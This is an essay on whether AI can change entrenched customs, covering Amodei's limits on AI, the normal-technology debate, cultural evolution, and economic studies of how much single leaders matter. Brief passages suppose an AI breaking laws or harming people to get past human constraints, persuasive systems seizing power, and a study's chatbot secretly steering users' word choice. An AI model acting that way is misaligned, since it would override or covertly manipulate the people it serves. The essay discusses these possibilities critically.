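Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes an intermediate view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He asks how much this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could achieve in five to ten years. Economists use the marginal return to labour or land to describe how much an extra unit adds when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes asking how much extra intelligence adds, and what else runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

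His list of limits includes the laws of physics, the speed of the outside world, missing data, and systems too chaotic to predict. It also includes what he calls constraints from humans, such as legal requirements, the behaviour of governments and people's willingness to change their habits. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. An AI could overcome some of these constraints by breaking laws or harming people, but he says an AI with the right goals would not want to.

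Suppose the water project takes ten years, two for design and eight for negotiations, votes and digging. An AI that designs a hundred times faster would cut the total to 8.02 years, and it could save much more only by shortening the other eight. Amodei expects AI to find ways around such limits over time, though never around all of them. For example, treating malaria may mean reaching millions of people every time they fall ill. A vaccine needed only once would be much easier to distribute, and releasing altered mosquitoes might take only a few central decisions.

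The same approach might work in Fukuyama's city. A cheap device that cleaned water at home would need no new pipes, and each household could buy one without waiting for the union or the minister, though the gangs might still object. Amodei notes that mobile phones spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa via the market, and that people eventually adopt most technologies that they can choose individually. He finds that the technologies that get stuck, like nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions, which is an important concession to Fukuyama. Since a device can't replace the approval of one's neighbours, this also suggests that many social norms will be hard to get around.

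Amodei is less confident about poverty than about medicine, because economies involve many human constraints, and corruption and poverty reinforce each other. But he thinks "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might match or exceed the growth of about 10% a year that several East Asian economies achieved in the late twentieth century. He leaves open how to get governments to adopt them while respecting self-determination. He also hopes AI could help dissidents. An AI organiser in everyone's pocket might end the kind of pluralistic ignorance that Kuran described in Eastern Europe, if the government could not block it. He warns that AI is also likely to give autocrats much better propaganda and surveillance.

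In *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, a brief post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen agreed with much of Amodei's essay. But he thinks human imperfections and existing legal and institutional constraints are more binding than Amodei does, so he expects slower progress. The two agree about what the limits are. In the water example, they would differ over how far those eight years could shrink, and neither offers a way to measure that.

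Other readers think Amodei concedes far too much. The LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* (2026) argues that he doubts both that intelligence beyond the human level would bring much more power to steer the world and that building it is practical. Its evidence includes his public remarks since 2013 and what Anthropic employees have told the author. Several commenters objected that a country of geniuses is already a superintelligence by the usual definitions, and that Amodei just expects it to have less impact than the author does. One commenter separated three questions: how intelligent a system can become, how much the world resists change, and how far a powerful system would hold back voluntarily. They guessed that the disagreement was mostly about the second and partly about the third.

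This seems right, and the third question is easy to overlook. In an interview quoted in the comments, Amodei says that "the real world has a lot of limiters", but also that an AI that did not have to care about humans might go to Mars and build its own society. He thinks the purpose of AI is to improve human society, and that there is a maximum rate at which this can happen humanely. If so, part of the limit would remain however intelligent the system became. A city can lay pipes faster if it doesn't consult residents, but most people would not count that as solving the problem.

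### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on the time that change takes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and expect its transformative effects to take decades, because each stage of the process has its own speed limit. Researchers first invent a method, then companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws change to make full use of them.

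The last stage often requires collective action. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the consequences of failing to modernise it have become obvious. They hold that many limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. They also point out that AI can make collective action problems worse. In legal services, for instance, if both sides in a dispute can produce arguments more cheaply, each may produce more and gain nothing.

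In slides from 2025, Narayanan reported that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, but in November 2026 the historian Lee Vinsel, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, still described people's adoption of it as the most normal imaginable. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from the claim that AI's impacts arrive gradually to the claim that it is continuous with past technologies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the "normal technology" framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for instance if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

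Slow adoption is a weaker objection than it seems when the habit is entrenched, because a five-hundred-year-old custom that ends after thirty years of help from AI has still changed. The more serious difficulty is that the final stage of adoption consists of the same problems AI is supposed to solve. A country that cannot agree to replace its air traffic control system may be no better at agreeing to let an AI reorganise that system.

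### Whether AI could acquire authority

Defenders of AI's potential can answer that social skill is a capability like any other. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, and says only that training AI to be good at tasks like coding does not particularly produce them. A reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a hypothetical system that combines a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. Such a system seems possible, which greatly weakens the argument from powerless physicists. It could probably get further with the union and the business owners than most human negotiators. But *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) reduces the whole dispute to whether AI can acquire every human ability, and this leaves out authority, which a person with every ability a mayor needs still lacks unless they hold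 the office.

The same forum reply points out that AI can run in thousands of copies that cooperate closely, which turns much of Grace's argument against her. If humans are powerful because they work in large groups and share what they learn, then a large group of AI systems could be powerful for the same reason, and Grace herself guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. A hundred thousand copies might supply the labour and expertise for another Manhattan Project, and they could speak to every household in the city in one afternoon. But extra copies would be a poor substitute for residents' consent, because they would not bring extra votes, and residents who distrusted one copy would have little reason to trust the rest.

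People might instead hand authority over to AI. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan describes a future where chief executives leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. If even a leading sceptic expects this, authority may not remain separate from intelligence for long. Grace mentions a less comfortable route, in which persuasive systems win power by convincing people that they are an oppressed minority. But people who stand to lose can resist through politics. *FP! Week In Review #41*, a newsletter from July 2026, mentions that Rhode Island had just regulated self-checkouts to protect jobs, and predicts an intense public backlash if AI brings much faster change.

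Handing authority to an AI would also have limited effect, because people can delegate only the powers they have. An executive's powers are often enough to reorganise a company, but a city's finance minister has fewer. If Fukuyama's city appointed an AI as finance minister, the AI would still lack the power to raise taxes, and the gangs would have no more reason to obey it than they had to obey the last minister. Giving it greater powers would require the agreement of many of the people blocking the pipes, or enough force to overrule them.

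## The view that culture changes, but no single agent steers it

People who hold a third view expect AI to change culture a great deal without anyone choosing the result. They think most collective behaviour already changes this way. For example, nobody in Fukuyama's city, including its ministers and gang leaders, decided how residents greet one another, what they serve at weddings or how many children they have, yet these habits changed over the generations.

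Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues define culture in *Machine Culture* (2023) as information that people acquire from one another and that can affect what they do. Researchers describe changes in culture as cultural evolution, using three terms from biology. Variation means that different versions of a habit exist. Transmission means that people pass a habit on by example or teaching, often with mistakes. Selection means that people adopt some versions more often than others. Habits can also spread or disappear by chance, which is called drift.

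Suppose some teams in a company answer messages at night and others don't. New employees copy whoever was promoted recently, and managers tend to promote people they see answering late in the evening. After a few years most teams answer at night, although nobody ordered it and most employees dislike it. Selection spreads whatever people copy, which may not be what they would choose for everyone.

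### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, apply this view to inventions. They compare a society to a brain in which each person is a neuron, and argue that a society can produce complex designs "without the need for a designer". New ideas come from lucky accidents, small improvements and the recombination of older ideas. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan improved them and made them a commercial success.

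An earlier model of Henrich's shows why the number of people matters. Each generation tries to copy its most skilled person, such as the best boatbuilder. Most learners end up worse than their teacher, but occasionally one is as good or better. If each learner has a 1% chance of this, a village with 20 learners has only an 18% chance of keeping up its standard for another generation. A group of islands with 300 learners in contact has a 95% chance. The village will probably lose some of its craft even if its people are just as clever. More accurate copying also helps, and so does greater variety in the results, if people can tell which results are better.

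Some evidence supports the model. On islands in Oceania, larger populations with more outside contact had more tools and more complex ones. In laboratory experiments, skills improved over successive "generations" of participants when each participant could learn from several people. In one experiment that began with experts, the skill declined faster in groups with fewer people to copy. The island comparison is only a correlation, though, and Muthukrishna and Henrich say they had to rely on case studies to show how much recombination matters.

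In LSE's *our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), a press release about the paper, Muthukrishna advised would-be innovators that it is better to be "social rather than smart". Muthukrishna (2026) restated the case in *The ‘lone genius’ myth is wrong and it’s holding back your business*, pointing out that Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus separately, and that Alfred Russel Wallace would have given us natural selection if Charles Darwin had never been born. He thinks the AI boom could likewise have had different leaders. He regards chatbots as the most powerful tools yet for drawing on the collective brain, because their training data include so much of what people have written. He advises one of the AI companies whose products he recommends in the article.

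On this account, AI would help more by combining previously separate ideas than by outthinking everyone. Muthukrishna also urges managers to become "network architects", who connect the right people with the right information. Such a manager influences what a group comes to believe without choosing the ideas. An AI system that introduced millions of people to one another could do the same on a much larger scale, so the collective-brain view leaves more room for steering than it first appears to.

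### From an idea to its adoption

When two people independently make the same discovery, the idea was likely at the time, but we can't tell from famous cases how often this happens. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate. In structural biology, where a shared database records nearly all results, about 2.9% of the proteins studied involved more than one independent discovery. If an idea has a 2 to 3% chance each year of occurring to somebody else, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody else will publish it within twenty years. Ideas that look important in advance attract more researchers, and if the yearly chance is 10%, the twenty-year figure drops to 12%.

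(Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025) quotes the writer Brian Potter, who reviewed the history of technology and concluded that multiple invention was "extremely common". The two findings are probably compatible, because histories of technology mostly cover inventions that turned out to matter. Muthukrishna's argument is therefore well supported for calculus and evolution, but less so for ideas whose importance nobody could foresee.

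Clancy also describes how the Cold War separated American and Soviet mathematicians. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might help. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. The episode suggests that connections between people matter and that ideas are not simply in the air.

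Institutions may also ignore an idea that many people have had. According to *Scurvy and the Foundations of the Science of Nutrition*, two English sea captains recognised around 1600 that lemon juice prevented scurvy, and an East India Company physician recommended it in a book. The naval surgeon James Lind tested citrus fruit in 1747. When the physician Gilbert Blane later asked the Admiralty to give every sailor lemon juice, it replied that Lind's evidence was unpersuasive and lemons were too expensive. Hektoen International reports that a fleet following Blane's advice then lost nobody to scurvy in six months, but that the Admiralty ordered a daily ration only in 1795, after Blane lobbied further.

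By then the idea was about two centuries old. No one person was essential to its discovery, but adopting it required approval from an institution that could refuse, and perhaps Blane's persistence. Many entrenched habits pose the same problem of adoption. The ten colleagues already know that they could stop answering messages at night, so it would not help them if a thousand people independently had the same thought.

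### Cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson agrees that modern societies are good at inventing things, but he thinks they have become worse at keeping their norms working. In *Our Big Oops*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he separates behaviour that a person or company can easily vary alone, such as business methods, from norms and game-theoretic equilibria that no one can easily change alone. The colleagues' late replies are a small example of the second kind.

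Hanson argues that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, which often faced war, famine and disease. If a culture drifted into norms that weakened it, its neighbours soon replaced it. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones and then, he thinks, into a single worldwide elite culture. Cultures rarely die now, while activists keep changing norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. Selection among whole cultures is therefore too weak to remove harmful norms, so they can accumulate.

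Hanson uses "harmful" to mean maladaptive, that is, bad for a culture's ability to last and spread. A maladaptive norm may still be pleasant to live under. His most plausible example is low fertility. He says the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews) have been doubling in number every twenty years. At that rate, 300,000 people would grow to nearly ten billion in three centuries.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* traces his reasoning to an analogy with biology, in which evolution between species matters more than evolution within them. An important weakness in the analogy is that societies copy one another much more readily than species do, so a society can drop a bad norm without dying out. It is also doubtful that the world has one elite culture. A reader of Hanson's blog argued that cable television and social media had split a shared culture into bubbles with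 different facts and heroes. Hanson relies on a broad sketch of history and gives few measurements. He explains well why a bad norm might survive, but gives much less reason to believe that norms in general are getting worse.

In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson expects AI to speed up the world's drift into strangeness, but he has also suggested that AI could offer a way out of that drift. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he observes that people dislike letting capitalism run more of human life but seem fairly willing to let it run the world of AI. AI systems with different customs could then compete, and those with bad customs would lose business. The obstacles he sees are that people might grow so fond of AI systems that they protect them from competition, or so afraid of them that they force them to keep to human culture.

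Even if this succeeded, it would create some new cultures that work well but leave human habits as they were. Competition would eliminate badly run groups of AI systems, but the ten colleagues would go on answering messages at night, unless AI took their jobs. The colleagues could copy the customs of the successful AI systems, but those customs would have survived because they suited workers that do not sleep or raise children. Hanson says that AI would add to selection only if its cultures evolved independently of human ones. One reader objected that he uses "adaptive" for several things, including the spread of a culture, the reproduction of its members and the profit an AI system makes for its owner.

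Hanson thinks culture could be steered deliberately. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he calls this the most promising remedy, apart from options he considers terrible or infeasible. People would have to learn how to manage culture, perhaps by studying companies first. They would also have to build governments that can achieve the goals they are given, and care more about whether their culture survives. He considers the last requirement the hardest. A highly capable AI might help a great deal with the research and the design of governments, but people would still have to want the result.

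### What people copy, and who needs them

AI can change human culture without having a culture of its own. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that it already affects cultural variation, transmission and selection. Chatbots pass on knowledge much as teachers do, and recommendation systems influence which songs, opinions and people someone comes across.

Their best example of AI adding variation is the board game Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. One of its wins came with the help of a move that it estimated a human would play once in 10,000 times. Judged by a program stronger than any human, professional players' decisions had improved very little since 1950, but they improved suddenly after AlphaGo's victory. Players learned from AlphaGo and also began to invent moves unlike its own or those of earlier players. Its developers had set out to build a program that won,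 and nobody planned what human players did afterwards. But a Go player can adopt a better move alone and soon find out whether it works, which isn't possible with a custom that people have to abandon together.

Companies choose the goals of their systems, but pursuing those goals can change how people behave as a side effect. For example, a recommendation system that maximises the time people spend on a site may show them a lot of angry posts, and they may conclude that anger is normal and expected. Such effects are hard to measure. Brinkmann and colleagues note that researchers once blamed algorithms for confining people to "filter bubbles" but now give more weight to people's own choices. It is also unclear how AI will affect culture overall, since a few dominant models might make cultures more alike, while personalised ones might leave people with little in common.

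Some AI researchers fear a slower and larger change. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they could not run without people. Governments have needed taxpayers and soldiers, and companies have needed workers, so both had to take some account of people's objections. If AI becomes the cheaper and better alternative in most of these roles, decision-makers at every level will be under pressure to rely on people less, even if nobody plans this or wants the outcome.

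In Fukuyama's city, the union can delay the new pipes because the old system depends on its members. If AI ran the system, the city could build the pipes more easily, but it could also ignore the workers about everything else. AI might therefore make it easier to change arrangements that people now defend, while weakening the feedback institutions use to learn what people want. However, pensioners in many democracies do little paid work and still have considerable influence, because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. A society might protect everyone's influence in a similar way, and it would be wise to do so early, while the people who need protection still have some bargaining power.

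### Speech, manners and authorship

The most detailed evidence of unplanned change concerns individual words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 824,634 podcast episodes, after screening out scripted speech, in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), which they have since extended to April 2026. ChatGPT's early versions greatly overused certain words, such as "delve". To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers combined usage data for other words that had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

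The share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate after 13 to 18 months (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was just over 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a mixed sample, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall. When the researchers substituted 28 earlier dates for ChatGPT's release, the words ChatGPT favours most showed no rise on average, which makes coincidence less likely.

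Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then dropped to 35% below the estimate in the mixed sample. By then many people recognised the word as typical of AI, and OpenAI's newer models had largely stopped using it. The study cannot separate these causes. Other words typical of AI, including "meticulous" and "showcase", have remained more common than before.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot had secret instructions to prefer one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants (3%) had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

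The podcasts show a change that nobody intended, but in the experiment the researchers chose the words beforehand and most people adopted them unknowingly. A company whose chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people could do the same without arguing for anything. It is unclear whether this would work for more than vocabulary. A person can start saying "meticulous" without any penalty, whatever other people say, but a family that gives up honour killing when others do not may lose its standing. The experiment was also limited to a single session with native English speakers recruited online.

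The evidence on manners is much thinner. Nield (2026), in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*, describes a paper proposing that people who often deal with customer-service AI will start to communicate in ways that machines process easily, which the paper calls "robotoid humanness". The paper did not test this on anyone, so for now it is a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by comparing how people write to human staff before and after months of dealing with a machine.

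AI has unsettled mathematicians' rules about who deserves credit for a proof. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) opened every new paper posted in two fields between 14 and 18 September and recorded whether it had a statement about AI. He also volunteered, in effect, to enforce a norm that his field had not yet settled, since he wanted to contact authors, very politely, and confront them with their duty to report their methods.

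Counting AI disclosure statements cannot show how many authors used AI without disclosing it. If readers think less of a proof that AI helped to find, authors who disclose its use are at a disadvantage to those who don't, even if all of them would prefer openness. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements, which could solve this collective action problem if those venues can detect omissions.

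It is also unclear what authorship now means. In an essay from a series on this question, Kretschmer asks who should bear the burden of checking papers that AI has made easy to produce. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, calls for action on the challenges that AI poses for mathematical research. Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, describes it as an attempt to stop AI from overpowering humans in the field. Nobody planned the disruption, but mathematicians, with the help of journals and an international union, are now trying to steer it by choosing the norm that will replace the old one.

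### Where the three views part

The three views lead to different expectations about history. If no single agent steers culture, replacing a leader should usually make little difference. People who stress authority would expect it to matter a good deal, at least where the leader has real power. They would also expect a decree to change a habit if the government can enforce it, while a student of cultural evolution might expect the decree to fail unless people were already changing the habit themselves. Other customs have ended without any command, and for these we need to know whether somebody organised the change or people simply copied their neighbours.

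The remaining disagreement is about what an AI without authority could do. It might need to persuade only a small share of a group before the rest followed, and AI agents might count towards that share, since they can form conventions of their own. But persuading people one at a time might not be enough. The LessWrong commenter's hopes depend most of all on whether AI can help people who distrust one another agree on a change and trust each other enough to make it.

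## How much difference have single leaders made?

A ruler's sudden death changes who leads a country but at first leaves its people, customs and institutions the same. Economists have therefore used such deaths to test how much difference single leaders make.

In the nineteenth century, the Scottish historian Thomas Carlyle argued that the history of the world is the biography of great men. The philosopher Herbert Spencer replied that a society must produce a great man before he can remake it. Leo Tolstoy went further in *War and Peace*, treating famous commanders as little more than labels for events that nobody controlled. He also thought that no method could settle the argument. The sociologist Max Weber took a middle position, arguing that a charismatic leader can change a great deal if neither bureaucracy nor tradition stands in the way.

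In *The Hero in History* (1943), the American philosopher Sidney Hook distinguished two kinds of historical figure. An "eventful" person happens to be present at a turning point, like the boy in the story who saves a Dutch town by putting his finger in a leaking dyke. Almost anyone in his place could have done the same. An "event-making" person helps to create the turning point through unusual intelligence, will or character. Hook's main example was Lenin, without whom he thought the October Revolution would not have happened.

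The studies below measure leader effects, meaning the part of a group's outcome that would have differed under another leader. A leader effect can be large even if the leader had no unusual ability, just as the boy in the story prevented a flood by putting his finger in a leaking dyke.

### Deaths in office

Comparing growth under different leaders is misleading because the economy influences who rules. Voters remove governments in recessions, and coups are rarer when growth is high. Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, such as Harold Holt, the Australian prime minister who drowned while skin-diving in 1967. These deaths are as likely in a boom as in a slump.

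Jones and Olken's data cover 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. In that time 105 leaders died in office, not counting those killed during coups. Assassins killed 28 of them, and Jones and Olken left these out because a failing economy might provoke an assassination. They could use 57 of the other 77 deaths, because these had growth figures for the years before and after and no other leader's death too close in time. The 57 leaders were about eight years older than the typical leader but otherwise similar, and earlier growth did not predict when they would die.

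For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, and the average change was almost exactly zero. We should expect this even if leaders matter, since a death may replace a bad leader with a good one or the reverse. But if leaders do matter, the changes, up or down, should be larger than usual.

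A simplified version of their calculation gives the size of the effect. Growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points from year to year. If leaders made no difference and each year's luck were independent, a five-year average would have a standard deviation of 6/√5, or 2.7 points. The difference between two such averages would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points and a variance of about 14.4. Around the 57 deaths the variance was 31% higher, at about 18.9. The extra 4.5 comes from two people, the leader who died and the successor, so each accounts for about 2.25. The square root of that is 1.5 points of growth a year.

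Jones and Olken estimate that a country whose leader is one standard deviation better than average grows about 1.5 percentage points faster each year, which would make it 16% richer after ten years than it would otherwise have been. Chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about 6% of the time by one of their tests and 2% by the other. The evidence is stronger for the 47 leaders who had been in power for at least two years. When Jones and Olken reran the analysis as if each leader had died five years earlier, they found nothing unusual.

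Individual cases are more dramatic, but they are weaker evidence. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, his successor turned to free markets and made peace with the insurgents, and growth averaged 2.4% a year. Jones and Olken accept that any one such case may be a coincidence, and growth did not appear to change after many of the 57 deaths.

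Jones and Olken found that a one-standard-deviation difference between autocrats changed growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effect was strong where there were no political parties or no legislature, but they found none where parties existed. They also found no effect in the poorest countries, and suggest that a weak state may leave its ruler with few means to change anything. Fukuyama's finance minister, who cannot raise taxes or control the gangs, is in a similar position.

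All this fits Weber better than Carlyle or Tolstoy, but economic growth is not a custom. The policy that changed most clearly after an autocrat's death was monetary policy, as measured by inflation. A ruler can change that by giving orders to a central bank, without anyone having to stop following a norm that their neighbours still enforce.

### Assassins who missed

Jones and Olken's later paper, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), examines an outcome closer to entrenched behaviour. Whether a serious assassination attempt succeeds is partly luck, even though attempts do not happen at random. In November 1939 Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb went off near where he had been speaking. The paper therefore compares attempts from 1875 to 2004 that killed a national leader with attempts that failed. It counts only attempts in which the attacker used the weapon. There were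 about 250 of these, and 59 killed the leader.

Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an assassin killed an autocrat than after an attempt failed. Killing democratic leaders made no such difference. Some of the 13 points may reflect what survivors did, since a ruler who survives an attempt has a reason to become more repressive. Even so, the chance outcome of an attack seems to have changed how countries were governed. The autocrats mattered mainly as obstacles to change. Other people had to carry out the change after their deaths, and the assassins may not have wanted it.

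### Leadership and luck

A sudden death also disrupts a government, and the disruption could alter growth even if the new leader is as good as the old one. When Jones and Olken left out the first two years after each death, their evidence became somewhat weaker. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a method that does not depend on deaths. They shuffled the order in which each country's leaders had served, keeping the length of each term the same, and checked whether the actual order fitted the growth figures better than the shuffled ones.

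Suppose a country grows by 4%, 4% and 1% in three successive years, with leader A in office for the first two and leader B for the third. Who was in office then accounts for all the variation in growth. In the false history, B serves first and A serves the last two years, and who was in office accounts for only a quarter of the variation. One country proves nothing, because a lucky streak could produce the same pattern. Over many countries, however, lucky streaks should fit the false histories as well as they fit the true one.

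In data from 1876 to 2010, the identity of national leaders accounted for 27.5% of the variation in growth, compared with an average of 24.4% in the false histories. Only 3 of the 1,000 false histories accounted for more than the real one. The gap understates the effect of leaders because real differences between them also improve the fit of the false histories. After correcting for this with simulations, Berry and Fowler estimate that differences between leaders explain about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. They then applied the method to other kinds of leader.

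| Leaders | Outcome | Share of variation due to leaders |
|---|---|---|
| National leaders, countries that were always autocracies | Economic growth | 23% |
| National leaders, countries that changed regime | Economic growth | 26% |
| National leaders, countries that were always democracies | Economic growth | No clear effect |
| US state governors | Property crime | 18% |
| US state governors | Income, employment | No clear effect |
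| Mayors of large US cities | Income, employment, crime | No clear effect |
| Heads of large US companies | Nine financial measures | Clear effect on one, cash holdings |
| American football coaches (NFL) | Games won | 21% |
| Basketball coaches (NBA) | Games won | 30% |

Luck can easily be mistaken for a leader's influence. When Berry and Fowler shuffled the mayors' terms, so that the names no longer meant anything, mayors still seemed to explain 61% of the variation in employment. This happens because whoever is in office while a city booms for ten years will look good.

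Coaches may matter so much because they decide who plays and can drop anyone who ignores instructions. The company results are more surprising, and Berry and Fowler offer two explanations. Chief executives may have little influence, or companies may hire so carefully that most of those they appoint would do about equally well. Likewise, if elections in a democracy eliminate both the worst and the most unusual candidates, replacing one winner with another will change little, even if replacing the winner with a random citizen would be a disaster.

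It is much easier to show that leaders differ than to identify the good ones. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth with a method used to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. They subtracted the growth of the surrounding region, compared each leader with others in the same country, and reduced what was left to allow for luck. They could distinguish the leader's effect from zero for only 44 of the 646 leaders who had served at least three years.

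Average growth during a leader's time in office is a poor guide to the leader's effect, because luck is large and terms are short. Easterly and Pennings estimate that leaders' true effects have a standard deviation of 1.33 percentage points of growth a year, compared with about 4.6 points for yearly luck. Averaged over a typical six-year term, luck still has a standard deviation of 4.6/√6, or about 1.9 points, which is larger than that of leaders' effects. As a result, assuming that all leaders are equally good gives smaller errors than judging them by average growth.

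Their highest-ranked leader is Seretse Khama, Botswana's first president. Output per person grew by 9.6% a year under him, and they credit him with about 3.3 percentage points of that. Deng Xiaoping, whose admirers credit him with China's boom, does not stand out statistically, because Chinese growth was erratic and was also high under most other Chinese leaders. Easterly and Pennings acknowledge that their method would miss a leader who permanently changed a country, since the successors would share the benefit.

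The three studies agree closely on how much national leaders differ in their effect on growth. A difference of one standard deviation between leaders corresponds to about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year in both Jones and Olken (the first study) and Berry and Fowler (the second), and 1.3 points in Easterly and Pennings. This agreement is a little weaker as evidence than it sounds because the studies cover many of the same countries and years. They also rely on official growth figures, which autocracies tend to exaggerate. If some rulers exaggerate more than others, part of the leader effect measured in autocracies may come from differences in reporting.

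The estimates diverge for democracies. Jones and Olken find no clear effect there, and neither do Berry and Fowler. Easterly and Pennings find that leaders differ by 1.04 points in established democracies and 1.35 elsewhere, a gap that could be due to chance. Growth is also much noisier outside established democracies, which makes good and bad autocrats hard to identify. In the journal version, *Leader value added* (2025), autocrats are still not much more likely than democratic leaders to stand out.

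A leader with more influence is not necessarily better to have. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compared democracies with two kinds of dictatorship. Dictatorships with working institutions grew about as fast as democracies. Whenever autocracy went with slower growth, the loss was concentrated in personalist regimes, where power rests with one individual. The likely causes include low private investment, poor public services and conflict. This counts against Alexander's hope that a single unrivalled ruler would end bad equilibria, though he could answer that the ruler he imagines, the "gardener", would be far wiser and kinder than any dictator in the data.

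### How a visible person can shift a norm

Growth studies do not explain how one person could change a norm. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson proposed a mechanism in *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms* (2015). In their model, people act one after another, and each interacts with the person before and the person after. Each chooses the same behaviour towards both, and wants to cooperate only if those two people are likely enough to cooperate.

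In a hypothetical permit office, one official succeeds another. An official who refuses bribes gains 3 from dealing with an honest predecessor or successor and loses 2 from dealing with a corrupt one. An official who takes bribes gets 0 either way. If *a* is the chance that the predecessor was honest and *b* the chance that the successor will be, refusing bribes is worth 2.5(*a* + *b*) − 2 on average, so it is the better choice only if *a* + *b* is more than 0.8.

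An official who follows a corrupt predecessor has an *a* of zero, so *b* must be above 80%. But the successor will have heard only rumours about this official's conduct, and will give little weight to a rumour of honesty in an office known for corruption. The official therefore expects the successor to take bribes, and takes them too. The norm persists although every official would be better off in an honest office.

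Now suppose that one official is prominent, meaning that all later officials will see exactly what she did. If she refuses bribes, her successor's *a* is 1, so refusing is his better choice whatever he expects of the future. If 10% of officials take bribes no matter what, she can be 90% confident that her successor will refuse. That is more than the 80% she needs, so she refuses. Going first is worthwhile for her because she knows her successor will see that she refused, even though she has not punished anyone or changed what anyone wants.

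The gain can fade because her successor is not prominent. The third official knows there was a 90% chance that the second was honest, but otherwise has only rumours to go on. If a bad rumour lowers his estimate to 20%, then to stay honest he needs to be more than 60% confident in the fourth official, who will also know him only by rumour. He may well start taking bribes. The chance that none of her first seven successors belonged to the incorrigible 10% is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Officials who know this are more willing to believe bad rumours, and those who foresee the decline have less reason to resist it. Honesty gradually becomes less common until another prominent person renews it.

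In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, how much a prominent person can change a norm depends on how much people care about matching the next generation compared with the last. When they care mostly about matching the last, a society's initial norm tends to persist, and a prominent person has little reason to break with it. When they care more about the next, a prominent person can lead others to a new norm, but a good norm is also more likely to erode.

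The model is theoretical, and real cases seldom show the effect of visibility alone. Kemal Atatürk appeared in public in a Western hat before Turkey banned the fez, but he also had police and courts. The mechanism also works only for coordination failures. If taking bribes paid best even in an honest office, the successor would take them despite the prominent official's example.

### Stars who keep a field as it is

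Prominent people can keep a habit in place as well as change it. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. They compared the small fields these scientists had worked in to similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive.

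After a star died, his or her collaborators published less in the field. Other scientists published about 8% more, and soon made up for the loss. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. Few of the stars were in a position to keep rivals out through journals or grants when they died, so outsiders seem simply to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure in his or her own field. Newcomers were also slower to enter fields where the star's former collaborators formed a close group or controlled funding and publication.

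An increase of 8% is modest, and the study cannot show what the stars would have discovered if they had lived. But it suggests that an exceptional person can unintentionally narrow what others try, by being so good that competing looks pointless.

### Office, fame and ability

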